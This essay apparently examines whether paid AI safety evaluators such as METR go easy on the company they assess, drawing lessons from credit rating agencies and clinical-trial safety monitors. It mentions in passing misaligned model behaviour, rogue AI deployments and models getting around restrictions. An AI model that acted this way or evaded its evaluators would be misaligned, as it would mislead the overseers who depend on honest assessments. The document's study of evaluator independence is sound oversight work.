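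A related test compares what one evaluator writes under different rules. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drafted a summary of its tests, Anthropic could edit it, and METR signed off on the result. METR (2026) worked under the same terms on Mythos 5.2. In observations dated September 23, it called that model a substantial step forward on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it probably couldn't fully automate AI research. METR had more control over the November assessment, which covered an early version of the same model and sounded more alarming. The two are compatible, since doubling the pace of research falls far short of automating it. METR had also seen much more internal information by November, so the comparison can't separate the effect of Anthropic's editing rights from the effect of better evidence.

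Statements that staff make in their own names are another clue. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that Anthropic appears to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", whereas METR's formal review said only that this was plausible. The difference may be due to timing, because the formal review judged Anthropic's models from mid-July and Cotra was writing after reading evidence that ran to October. However, institutions also often choose milder words than their employees would.

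No one appears to have published a comparison of paid and unpaid AI safety evaluators assessing the same model. Anthropic would be a natural place to try it, since it pays Accenture and doesn't pay METR. Both evaluators would need the same access, time and questions, and neither should see the other's draft. Even then, a difference in their findings could come from skill, and METR also has something to lose because it too needs Anthropic's permission.

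The comparison would also need many more judgments than anyone has. Moore and colleagues measured a bias of 8 percentage points in auditors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size, a study would need about 450 independent judgments from each kind of evaluator. METR graded only 36 claims, and many of them concern the same model, so they aren't independent. A small study could detect a badly compromised evaluator, but it would probably miss a slight bias.

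Later events have supported some of METR's unwelcome warnings. In May, METR objected that Anthropic had tried to rule out only the full automation of AI research, when a dramatic speed-up could come sooner. Six months later, it estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. METR also warned in May about small rogue deployments, less than two months before the Hugging Face attack.

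METR's reassuring judgments are harder to assess. In August, Anthropic raised its own rating for the risk of misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR had agreed with "very low" for Opus 4.6 in March, but the August report covered newer models, so the change doesn't show that METR was wrong. Mowshowitz also points out that METR's team had not expected AI research to accelerate so much. Their forecast was too reassuring, but it was a softened finding only if they had evidence for a more alarming one at the time.

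Catastrophes are also too rare to show whether an evaluator is too lenient. If ten models each carried a 5% risk of catastrophe and an evaluator called every one of them "very low", there would be about a 60% chance that no catastrophe happened and the evaluator looked right. Predictions about smaller, more frequent events, such as how often a model will get around a restriction in the next six months, would reveal leniency much sooner. METR recommended in October 2025 that Anthropic make more predictions about its models in advance. If evaluators published their own predictions, readers could check whether the errors tended to favour the company they were evaluating.

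## What happened to credit ratings when the rated companies paid?

Credit ratings became slightly more generous when borrowers began to pay for them. Later studies found that ratings were more generous when the borrower was a large client, the debt was hard to analyse, or an analyst was about to join the company under review. Researchers can measure these effects because agencies have published many thousands of ratings, and borrowers later repay or default. The reforms after the 2008 financial crisis did not change who pays for ratings, and the evidence on whether ratings improved is mixed.

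### How borrowers came to pay

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debt. Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch give AAA to the safest debt and D to debt already in default, and Moody's uses a similar scale. Most letter grades have three steps, called notches, such as A+, A and A−. Debt rated BBB− or above counts as investment grade. Many pension funds and insurers are not allowed to buy anything lower, so a borrower just above that line has more potential lenders than one just below it and usually pays less interest.

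Rating agencies used to sell their ratings to investors, but this worked badly once subscribers could easily share them. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) cites the observation that the model gave way in the early 1970s, just as cheap photocopying spread. Under the issuer-pays model that replaced it, the borrower pays the agency to rate its debt, and everyone else reads the rating for free. In 2008, S&P charged companies up to 0.0425% of the sum borrowed for most transactions, with a minimum of $67,500, so a $500 million bond could bring in about $210,000.

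Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P followed in July 1974. For the four years in between, Moody's depended on issuers while S&P still depended on subscribers, and both rated many of the same bonds. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P before S&P switched. After the switch, S&P's ratings rose until the gap disappeared.

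S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average, enough to lower a borrower's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and save it $51,000 a year in 1974 money. A change in the economy can't easily explain the rise, since it should have affected Moody's ratings too. The comparison doesn't show which agency was more accurate, and S&P may have been too strict while subscribers paid. But its ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. If S&P had just been correcting its strictness, it would have had no reason to raise only those ratings.

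Investors who pay for ratings can want generous ones too. An insurer that may hold only investment-grade bonds but wants a high return benefits if an agency upgrades a risky bond to investment grade. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, which investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher yields. Other research is more favorable to the older investor-paid model. In a 2013 comparison, for example, Rapid Ratings, which charges subscribers, gave more accurate and timelier ratings than Moody's.

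### Large clients and old clients

Investment banks that package loans into securities deal repeatedly with the same few rating agencies, so an agency that loses one bank as a client can lose a lot of work. In *Structured debt ratings*, Efing and Hau (2015) tested whether agencies favoured the banks and other issuers that gave them the most business. Issuers divided their business among the agencies differently. Between 1999 and 2011, for example, Bank of America gave S&P 76% more of this rating business than it gave Fitch, while Royal Bank of Scotland gave the two about the same amount.

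Efing and Hau examined 1,404 deal-agency pairs from 672 deals, nearly all European. They converted each deal's ratings into the extra interest investors typically demanded at those ratings, so a lower figure meant a better rating. They adjusted for loan quality, protection against losses and fixed differences between issuers. When an agency and an issuer did one standard deviation more business together, the deal's figure was lower by 41% of the average figure. The advantage was larger for complicated deals and during the 2004–2006 boom.

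Some of this link could run the other way, because an issuer might give more work to an agency whose methods happened to suit its loans. But documents from the US Justice Department's lawsuit against S&P make it easier to believe that the prospect of business influenced ratings. A 2004 memorandum gave S&P's "Client Value Managers", who looked after commercial relationships, a role in discussions about rating criteria.

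Long relationships with a rating agency also seem to help borrowers. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer agency relationships had better ratings than similar companies, but didn't default less often. If the agencies had simply come to know their clients better, the companies with higher ratings should have defaulted less. Investors apparently noticed some of the gap between ratings and risk, because they demanded a discount on these companies' bonds.

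Rating agencies also sell other services, such as data and analysis. Since 2010, Indian regulators have required agencies to disclose whether they sell these services to the companies they rate. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* describes a study by Baghai and Becker that used these disclosures and found that ratings were about 0.3 notches higher when the agency also sold the company other services.

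### Analysts who join the companies they rate

An analyst may have a personal reason to please a client even if the agency doesn't care about the fee. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, studied analysts who left to work for companies they had rated. They compared each analyst's ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies, before and after the period in which the analyst might have been looking for a job. The analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before they moved, but the researchers found no sign that they inflated other companies' ratings.

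That second result makes general optimism an unlikely explanation. It also shows why checking an analyst's average accuracy might miss the problem, since one inflated rating among dozens of sound ones barely changes the average.

The prospect of a job at an investment bank can also make analysts work harder. *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2019) followed 245 Moody's analysts and 24,406 of their ratings of loan-backed securities from 2000 to 2009. More than a quarter of the analysts later joined a prestigious investment bank that underwrote deals rated by Moody's, and 13% joined one whose deals they had rated themselves. The study measured accuracy by how much a separate Moody's team later corrected the original rating. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than their peers were 5.5 percentage points more likely to get such a job, an increase of 78%.

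To separate ambition from talent, Kempf looked at periods when banks were hiring more, and at what happened after colleagues who had started in the same year left for banks. A one standard deviation increase in an analyst's chance of being hired was associated with ratings that were 38–44% more accurate. But rating a particular bank's deals generously raised an analyst's chance of a job there. Kempf therefore thought that banning analysts from joining companies they had recently rated would do less harm than banning them from joining any bank.

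AI evaluators face the same two incentives. A reputation for finding dangerous behaviour may help a tester get hired somewhere in the industry, but a tester in job talks with the company they are assessing, as one at METR was in 2026, has a reason to go easy on that company.

### When the model gave the wrong answer

The largest failures involved collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are pools of loans or bonds whose income goes to investors in a fixed order. Investors in the top slice are paid first, so they lose money only if a large part of the pool defaults. An agency used a computer model to estimate how large the top slice could be and still be safe enough for a AAA rating. The larger that slice, the more the bank could sell at a high price.

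Banks had free access to the agencies' software, so they usually knew the likely result before they asked for a rating. They could then argue with the agency about its assumptions. If the two sides couldn't agree, the bank could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another agency.

*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) used data from one of the three big rating agencies on 916 CDOs to compare the AAA slice that the agency's model allowed with the slice the agency approved. According to an earlier draft (Griffin and Tang, 2009), the approved slice was larger in 84% of the cases where the two differed, and on average the agency added 12.1 percentage points of the pool to the AAA slice.

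The agency made its largest additions where the model's result was least favorable to the bank. In the fifth of CDOs with the smallest AAA slices, the model supported an AAA rating for 42.6% of the pool, and the agency approved 69.4%. In the fifth with the largest, the model supported about 85% and the agency added almost nothing. Griffin and Tang found that neither the manager's experience nor features such as insurance and extra collateral, which could have justified overruling the model, explained the additions. CDOs with larger additions later suffered worse downgrades.

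The agency had also been using a looser standard than the one it published. Until April 2007, 91.2% of its AAA CDOs met only its requirement for AA. Counting both this and the additions, Griffin and Tang calculated that the average AAA slice had the protection of a BBB one, which is eight notches lower and close to the bottom of investment grade.

The figures can't show what the analysts were thinking. The agencies told Congress that nobody had compromised their standards, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, had searched more than two million emails and found only a few embarrassing ones. In the best known, an analyst wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it." But the pattern could have arisen without misconduct, because analysts can favor a client without meaning to, as the auditors in Moore and colleagues' study did.

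A comparison inside one agency suggests that incentives mattered. Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, compared the division that rated new CDOs with the department that monitored them afterwards, which had different financial incentives. The ratings division made more favourable assumptions, and CDOs that benefited from them were more likely to be downgraded. The monitoring department had apparently produced useful warnings that the ratings division didn't use.

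*The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) reports that more than 11,000 of the downgrades in 2007 and 2008 were of securities first rated AAA. The Progressive Policy Institute, which defends the issuer-pays model, points out that even among mortgage securities and CDOs, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over the following ten years. So the ratings still ranked the debts in roughly the right order. But they would have done so even if every rating had been three notches too high, and investors who took AAA to mean almost no risk would still have lost money.

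### Three honest raters

Published ratings can be too high on average even if no agency does anything wrong, because an issuer can ask several agencies for a rating and publish only the highest. This practice is called ratings shopping.

Suppose a security deserves exactly BBB and three agencies rate it independently. Each agency is right on average, but its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one notch, so about two-thirds of its ratings fall within one notch of the truth. One agency might rate the security 0.6 notches too low, another 0.2 too high and the third 1.1 too high. The issuer pays the third agency, and the public sees only that rating.

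The average of the highest of three such ratings is

true rating + 3/(2√π) × standard deviation ≈ true rating + 0.85 notches,

a classic result that appears in *A Formula for the Expected Value of the Maximum*. Investors would get ratings that were almost a full notch too high, from three agencies with no bias at all. The inflation depends on how many agencies the issuer asks and what it has to publish:

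| What investors see | Average inflation |
|---|---|
| One agency, chosen before anyone has rated the security | 0 |
| The better of two ratings | 0.56 notches |
| The best of three | 0.85 notches |
| The best of five | 1.16 notches |
| The average of the best two out of three | 0.42 notches |
| The lower of the best two out of three | 0 |

The last row is zero because the lower of the best two ratings is the middle one of the three. An investor who knew that the issuer had asked three agencies could also correct a single published rating by subtracting 0.85. But investors can't distinguish an issuer that keeps the other two ratings private from one that asked only one agency, and subtracting 0.85 would be unfair to the latter.

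Shopping for ratings inflates them less if the agencies make the same mistakes. If three-quarters of the variation in their errors is common to all three, the highest of the three ratings is only 0.42 notches too high on average. Shopping therefore can't explain an error that every agency shared, such as underestimating how many mortgages would default at once.

The bias also shrinks when the raters mostly agree. With a standard deviation of 0.2 notches, the best of three ratings is on average only 0.17 notches too high. Skreta and Veldkamp, in a column for CEPR, a network of economists, argue that this explains why issuer-pays caused so little visible trouble for three decades. Issuers gained little from shopping for ratings on simple bonds because agencies rated them nearly identically. Complicated securities left more room for disagreement, which even gave issuers that planned to shop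 a reason to make their products more complicated.

Shopping for ratings is also much harder with ordinary corporate bonds. Moody's and S&P rate essentially all corporate bonds sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the company pays, because they can work from the company's published accounts. The issuer of a CDO could keep an agency from rating it by withholding the data, much as an AI company can deny evaluators access to a private model.

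Some evidence suggests that ratings shopping inflated CDO ratings. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that slices rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, as one would expect if other agencies had offered lower ratings. But Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that AAA slices rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one, which shopping alone doesn't explain. They also found that agencies gave higher ratings than their own models supported when a competitor was more lenient. An agency that expects to lose the work may match its rival's rating, in which case publishing both ratings doesn't protect anyone.

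### More competition

Many politicians and investors expected more competition to improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this using the growth of Fitch. In the typical industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others.

The ratings of Moody's and S&P were higher and less informative to investors where Fitch had grown most. In one test, companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as investment-grade companies when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when its share was high. Becker and Milbourn's preferred explanation is that an agency protects its reputation because it expects that reputation to bring good profits later. If competition is going to reduce those profits, the reputation is worth less, and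 the agency has less reason to work at being accurate.

The result is disputed. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, controlled more fully for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. Industries where Fitch grew may have differed in ways that also affected their ratings. Neither study covers CDOs, whose issuers could actually avoid a strict agency. Griffin and colleagues' evidence suggests that competition did harm in that market.

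### What lawmakers changed

The United States passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, and the European Union adopted a series of rules between 2009 and 2013. Both still allowed issuers to pay for their own ratings but tried to limit the damage this could do.

| Reform | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of sales from analysis (US and EU) | Staff who sell ratings or negotiate fees can't take part in deciding them | Analysts still know who the large clients are |
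| Look-back review (US) | When an analyst joins a company after helping to rate it in the previous year, the agency must check those ratings and correct any that the conflict influenced | The agency reviews its own work, after investors have used it |
| Equal data access (US) | Issuers of structured debt must make the data they give a paid agency available to other registered agencies | Nobody pays for the extra rating |
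| Rotation (EU) | Issuers must change agencies after four years | It covers only re-securitisations, which repackage existing structured debt |
| Two ratings (EU) | Issuers of structured debt must hire at least two agencies | The issuer chooses both |
| Assignment board (US, not adopted) | A board would choose the agency for a new structured security | Congress replaced it with a study |

The rule giving agencies equal access to data targets the cause of ratings shopping. If an issuer rejects a strict agency, that agency can still rate the security and publish the result. But it would be doing expensive work for free and annoying a possible client, and agencies have seldom used the rule this way.

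Mählmann found that ratings drifted upward as relationships between agencies and issuers grew longer, which supports rotation. In 2011 the European Commission proposed a much wider rotation rule than the one that eventually passed. Opponents feared that new agencies would know less about the companies they took over, and a new agency might also be generous to win its next client. The rule that passed applies to a market that had mostly disappeared after the crisis, so it has hardly tested the idea. The EU also requires agencies to disclose which issuers asked them for a preliminary rating, even if the issuer then went elsewhere. This helps investors recognise ratings shopping, though they don't learn what the rejected rating was.

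The proposed reform that would have changed the most was a board to assign rating agencies. In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken to create a board, made up mostly of investors, that would pick the agency to give each structured security its initial rating. Issuers would still have paid for the ratings, but they could no longer have rewarded lenient agencies with business. Factories in the Gujarat experiment were similarly unable to choose their auditors. Opponents argued that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve, and that investors might mistake an assigned rating for a government endorsement. House and Senate negotiators replaced the amendment with an instruction to the SEC to study the matter. The SEC reported in December 2012 and held a public discussion the following May, but never created the board.

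### Did ratings improve?

Dodd-Frank also made it easier for investors to sue rating agencies over bad ratings and for the SEC to punish the agencies. Agencies had usually defended themselves by arguing that ratings were opinions, which the US Constitution protects as free speech. Under the new law, an investor only had to show that the agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate properly.

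*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Tang and Palia, 2014) compared corporate bond ratings from before the Act passed in July 2010 with those from then until May 2012. It counted a false warning whenever a bond was rated below investment grade but didn't default within a year. After the law passed, the odds of a false warning were 1.84 times as high. If the chance had been 20% before, for example, it would have risen to about 32%. Most bonds below investment grade don't default in any given year, so many of these warnings were reasonable ratings, but that was also true before the law and doesn't explain the increase.

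Investors also seemed to take downgrades less seriously. The average fall in a bond's price after a downgrade shrank from 1.02% before the law to 0.65% after it. Dimitrov and colleagues think agencies were protecting themselves from lawsuits. An agency risks being sued if it gives a good rating to a company that then fails, but nobody sues over a poor rating for a company that survives. Investors who know this will give the agency's poor ratings less weight, even when those ratings are right. The increase in false warnings was much larger in industries where Fitch was weak and where, according to Becker and Milbourn, Moody's and S&P had more reputation to protect.

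Too much caution also causes problems. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) found that companies with low ratings borrowed and invested significantly less after the Dodd-Frank Act than similar companies with no rating. One provision of the act would have made agencies liable as experts for ratings in official sales documents, so the agencies refused to let issuers print them there. Sales of some loan-backed securities stopped until the SEC suspended the provision for structured debt.

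Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, in *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They studied 1,180 rating changes between 2003 and 2014 and separated the years before the crisis from the crisis itself. Downgrades of simple bonds affected prices more after Dodd-Frank than before the crisis, by between 0.71 and 1.11 percentage points. Downgrades of complex bonds, such as those of banks or companies with many lines of business, had about the same effect as before the crisis.

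The two studies' results may differ partly because of what they compare. Dimitrov and colleagues' earlier period began in 2006, so it included the crisis, when Jankowitsch and colleagues found the strongest reactions to downgrades. A return to calmer markets could therefore look like ratings had become less informative. Dimitrov and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for economic conditions, but it is hard to adjust fully for a financial panic. Their study also ended before the SEC had finished its rules on agencies' internal controls, so it mainly tests the effect of threatened punishment. It can't show whether separating sales from analysis or reviewing departed analysts' work improved ratings.

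More recent evidence suggests that large clients still get favours. Some loans automatically charge a higher interest rate if the borrower's credit rating falls. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, found that agencies were slower and less likely to downgrade companies with such loans when a downgrade would raise the rate, especially if the company was one of the agency's most profitable clients. S&P had agreed in 2015 to pay about $1.4 billion, and Moody's in 2017 to pay $864 million, to settle government claims over their ratings before the crisis. According to Herpfer and Maturana, the settlements did not prevent these inflated ratings.

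Regulators have also found breaches of the new rules. In November 2022 S&P agreed to pay $20 million over a mortgage security it had rated in 2017. S&P had given the issuer early feedback that contained a calculation error. When its analysts arrived at a less favourable result, sales staff pressed them to stick to the original figures. The SEC found that the sales staff had sent so many messages, with such urgency, that they had become participants in the rating. S&P reported the matter itself, which suggests that the rule separating sales from ratings gave its compliance staff something to enforce, even though it hadn't stopped the pressure.

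In September 2024 six agencies, including all of the big three, agreed to pay the SEC a combined total of more than $49 million because staff had discussed ratings business on personal phones and the agencies had not kept the messages. Without such messages, a regulator can't check whether sales staff pressed an analyst, though their absence isn't evidence of inflated ratings. The EU's markets regulator fined Scope Ratings, a German agency, about €2.2 million in March 2024 for failing to manage conflicts of interest properly.

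### How AI evaluation differs

Defaults are public and dated, so Griffin and Tang could see which CDOs later got into trouble and say that the agency's additions were harmful, and Mählmann could reject the idea that old clients were simply safer. No comparable record exists for checking an AI evaluator's claim that the risk of a catastrophe is "very low". Credit rating researchers could also compare several agencies' opinions of the same bond on a common scale, but two AI evaluators rarely assess the same model with the same access, and each writes its conclusions in its own words.

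Even with this record, only a crisis exposed the CDO ratings as too generous. Bonds often take ten or twenty years to mature, and AAA debt should almost never default, so a generous AAA rating looks the same as a deserved one for years. The agencies also had very little historical data on the new products. They failed worst at judging very small risks in unfamiliar systems, which is the part of their work that most resembles AI evaluation.

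Investors read ratings every day and have money at stake, so their trades show within hours whether they believe a downgrade. The discounts in Mählmann's study show that investors had noticed something wrong with long-standing clients' ratings. No market price reflects what readers think of an AI safety report. If they privately doubt it, neither the evaluator nor the company finds out, and researchers can't measure that doubt.

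Rules that barred some investors from owning bonds rated below investment grade gave borrowers an unusually strong reason to want inflated ratings. A bond just above the line was worth more to these investors than one just below it, even if they thought the two were equally risky. So far, very few laws give an AI company a comparable reward for a favourable report from an outside evaluator. The pressure on AI evaluators may therefore be weaker than it was on the rating agencies, at least until governments make permission to release a model depend on evaluators' conclusions.

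## How do clinical trials protect safety monitors from the sponsor?

A company that tests a new drug usually chooses and pays the experts who monitor patients' safety. Their strongest protection is that the company can't see the results they are judging. The two sides also agree on rules before the trial, and a regulator can read the experts' records afterwards. These protections can fail. In the VIGOR trial of the painkiller Vioxx, the monitors voted to continue despite early signs of heart risk, and their chair had financial ties to the manufacturer.

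### Inside a data monitoring committee

In a typical large trial, each patient is randomly assigned to the new drug or a comparison treatment, and neither the patients nor their doctors know which. This blinding keeps people's hopes from affecting the results, but someone still has to check whether the drug is killing people while the trial is running. A data monitoring committee, independent of the trial's sponsor (the company or agency responsible for it), does this by reviewing interim results, and it can advise stopping the trial.

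The idea goes back to 1967, when advisers to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) recommended such committees. They worried that people closely involved in a trial might not judge its early results objectively, much as Moore and colleagues later argued about auditors. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines can go on sale in the United States, and the FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) describes how a committee should work:

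1. The sponsor and the committee agree on a written charter, ideally before the first patient enrols. It says when the committee will meet, who can attend and which data the members will see. The FDA can ask to read it in advance.
2. The sponsor appoints the members and screens them for conflicts of interest. A committee can have as few as three members, usually doctors in the relevant field and at least one statistician. Doctors who are enrolling patients in the trial should not serve, and people with strong opinions about the drug may be a poor choice.
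3. A separate statistician, preferably from outside the company and with no part in running the trial, prepares the results for each group. The reports often refer only to "Group A" and "Group B", and members get the key separately in case somebody loses a report.
4. Each meeting usually has an open session, where the sponsor's staff can discuss matters such as recruitment and dropouts but see no results by group.
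5. The sponsor's staff then leave, and the members compare the two groups in a closed session with the statistician.
6. The committee sends the sponsor a written recommendation. If it wants no changes, one sentence is enough. If it does want a change, it explains why and includes only as much data as the sponsor needs to decide.

The closed session has to be strict because people can reveal results without meaning to. The FDA warns that even one discreet employee who has seen the figures could give them away through a facial expression. The committee keeps the minutes of closed sessions to itself until the trial ends, after which the FDA can ask for them.

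Sponsors sometimes want to see results early for business reasons, such as deciding whether to build a factory. The FDA advises against this. It says a sponsor with a compelling need should send the committee written questions, preferably yes-or-no ones, and share the answers only with the few employees who need them.

American law requires a data monitoring committee only for certain emergency research on patients who can't give consent. For most other trials, the FDA recommends but doesn't require one when patients could die or suffer serious harm. The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) is a draft that would replace the 2006 guidance. It extends the advice on financial ties to cover ties with the sponsor's direct competitors, and sets out the minimum contents of a committee's charter. Advarra, which sells services to trial sponsors, notes in *The Data Monitoring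 Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* that the draft is neither final nor in effect. In 2026 the FDA still listed the 2006 guidance as final.

### Who pays the monitors

This arrangement looks weak by the standards of the Gujarat pollution experiment, because the sponsor picks and pays the monitors. The FDA acknowledges that committees are rarely, if ever, entirely independent of the sponsor, and describes independence as "on a continuum". The European Medicines Agency also accepts, in its *Guideline on Data Monitoring Committees* (2005), that sponsors usually appoint the members and often pay them.

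Both regulators try to remove other ties instead. Members should have no financial interest in the trial's outcome, and the FDA advises against any continuing financial relationship with a commercial sponsor apart from the committee fee. The European guideline also treats it as a conflict of interest if a member plans to co-write the published results or sits on the committee of another sponsor's trial in the same disease.

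Blinding the sponsor does more than any of these rules to limit the effect of its money. A drug company that doesn't know which group is doing better can't press the committee to overlook a particular bad result, whereas banks could argue with rating agencies because they usually knew what ratings the agencies' models would produce. Blinding also benefits the company, because it can change its trial in response to news from another one without being accused of changing the plan to suit results it has already seen.

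Blinding doesn't remove every reason to please the sponsor. A member who hopes to serve on the company's next committee may not want to seem quick to stop trials. The statistician may feel pressure too, and the FDA concedes that hiring an outside statistician may not remove it entirely. Regulators could insist on monitors with no past ties to the industry, but the FDA warns that defining independence too narrowly could exclude the most knowledgeable researchers. A narrow definition could have the same effect in AI evaluation.

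The committee can't force the sponsor to follow its advice either. Under the European guideline, the sponsor can disregard all or part of it. But if the sponsor then applies to sell the drug, it is expected to include all the committee's reports in the application, even those from closed sessions. A sponsor that ignored a warning would have to explain itself to the regulators deciding whether it can sell the drug.

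### A stopping rule with numbers

Committees usually agree in advance how strong the evidence must be before they recommend ending a trial early. Suppose a company tests a heart drug on two equally large groups and plans to continue until 200 patients have died. The committee compares the groups after every 40 deaths. If the drug has no effect, each death is equally likely to occur in either group, but chance will still produce gaps between their death counts.

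By the usual standard, a gap is statistically significant if a drug with no effect would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. But the committee checks the data five times, so a drug with no effect will show a significant gap in one direction or the other at some point in about 14% of such trials. A sponsor that could stop as soon as the results looked good would therefore get many more false successes.

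A common remedy, which the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published in 1979, demands much stronger evidence at the early looks. For five equally spaced looks, the committee needs a gap of at least

2.04 × √(planned number of deaths) = 2.04 × √200 ≈ 28.9 deaths.

The gap is always an even number here, because the total is even at every look, so the committee needs a gap of 30.

| Deaths so far | Gap that would look significant by itself | Gap the rule requires | Smallest split that meets the rule |
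|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 14 | 30 | 35 against 5 |
| 80 | 18 | 30 | 55 against 25 |
| 120 | 22 | 30 | 75 against 45 |
| 160 | 26 | 30 | 95 against 65 |
| 200 | 28 | 30 | 115 against 85 |

This keeps the chance of a false result over the whole trial at about 5%. The rule makes it much harder for the sponsor to declare success early, but only slightly harder at the end, when the required gap is 30 instead of 28.

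Suppose that at the second look 50 patients have died in the comparison group and 30 in the drug group. Under the rule, the trial continues, and by the end the drug's advantage may grow or may shrink to almost nothing. Without the rule, the company would have a tempting case for stopping at the second look, since the gap looks significant and the drug seems to be saving lives.

Committees normally ask for less proof of harm than of benefit to stop a trial. The charter might say that the committee will consider stopping if the drug group has 20 more deaths than the comparison group. This threshold would raise a false alarm in roughly 12% of trials of harmless drugs, which the sponsor and the committee might accept to protect patients. If 50 patients then died on the drug and 30 without it, the sponsor could still ask to wait for a gap of 30, but it would have already agreed to 20 before anyone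 knew which side that threshold would help.

In an invented example, a team testing an AI model called Heron chose a 60% threshold only after seeing the results. Heron's result was 55%, so it would have failed if the team had written down a 50% threshold before the first trial.

A stopping rule still leaves room for judgment. The FDA says a committee can recommend continuing after the results cross the stopping threshold, for instance if the drug clearly works but new side effects have appeared. Sponsors usually propose the statistical method, so a weak committee could accept a lenient one at the start. The rule also covers only the outcomes its writers thought to measure.

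### AstraZeneca's 79%

On March 22, 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its Covid vaccine had been 79% effective against symptomatic illness in a trial of about 32,000 people, most of them in the United States. Late that night, the trial's monitors wrote to the company and to government officials that the figure was "outdated and potentially misleading".

AstraZeneca's announcement used 141 confirmed cases from before February 18. The monitors had already called that result unstable because doctors still had to review many possible cases, according to *AstraZeneca used 'outdated and potentially misleading' data that overstated effectiveness* (2021), a *Washington Post* story reprinted by The Nation Thailand. With data up to March 16, effectiveness was 75%, and the monitors warned it could fall to 69% once doctors had reviewed 33 remaining cases. In their letter, they accused AstraZeneca of choosing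 the most favourable data over the most complete.

In AstraZeneca's defense, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that the monitors had approved the interim analysis the Friday before, and that the company's team had reviewed the newer cases and thought they would barely change the result. Nobody had called the company to discuss the problem before the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of NIH, made it public overnight.

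Two days after that, AstraZeneca published a fuller analysis that put efficacy at 76% (Paton and Cortez, 2021, *AstraZeneca revises vaccine efficacy down to 76% after criticism of U.S. trial*). The margin of uncertainty ran from 68% to 82% (Moran, 2021, *Full analysis*), so the earlier figure of 79% had been within the plausible range. The version that Falsey and colleagues published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that September put efficacy at 74%, within the range the monitors had given.

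The monitors were right that the headline figure would fall, but it fell only slightly and the vaccine still worked. Angela Rasmussen, a virologist at Georgetown University, blamed AstraZeneca for the episode and worried that it would put people off all Covid vaccines. An evaluator who publicly corrects a company can do some harm even when the correction is accurate.

These monitors were unusually well placed to object. NIH had appointed all eleven to oversee the government-backed vaccine trials, so AstraZeneca could not replace them. They sent their letter to officials as well as the company, while most committees write only to the sponsor that appointed them. David DeMets, a biostatistician who had served on such committees for nearly half a century, said it would be "very uncommon" for a committee to challenge a news release. He also said that sponsors rarely contradict their monitors,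 so public disputes may be rare partly because there is usually little to dispute.

### Vioxx and the VIGOR trial

The VIGOR trial began in January 1999 to test whether Vioxx, made by Merck, caused fewer serious stomach problems than an older painkiller, naproxen. About 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis took part, half on each drug. Vioxx did cause fewer stomach problems, but more of the patients taking it had heart attacks.

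The monitoring committee saw early signs of the heart risk. In 2006, NPR reported from internal documents that 79 patients on Vioxx had died or had serious heart problems by November 1, 1999, compared with 41 on naproxen. In its minutes, the committee called the trends "disconcerting" but noted that the numbers were small, and it voted to continue the trial. In December, the risk on Vioxx was still about twice as high as on naproxen. The committee voted to continue again but asked Merck for a plan to analyse the heart results.

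The numbers were small, but the gap was hard to explain by chance. If the two drugs had been equally safe, a split at least as uneven as 79 to 41 would occur in fewer than one in a thousand trials. That figure somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence, because a committee that compares many kinds of side effect will find some large gaps by chance. Even so, the split is much stronger evidence than the 50 to 30 split that would trigger the harm rule in the invented heart trial.

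The members had good reason to hesitate, because nobody in the trial took a placebo, so the gap could have meant that Vioxx caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. Vioxx was also sparing some patients dangerous stomach bleeding. But the trial had no stopping rule for heart problems, so the members had already seen the data when they had to decide how much evidence would justify stopping.

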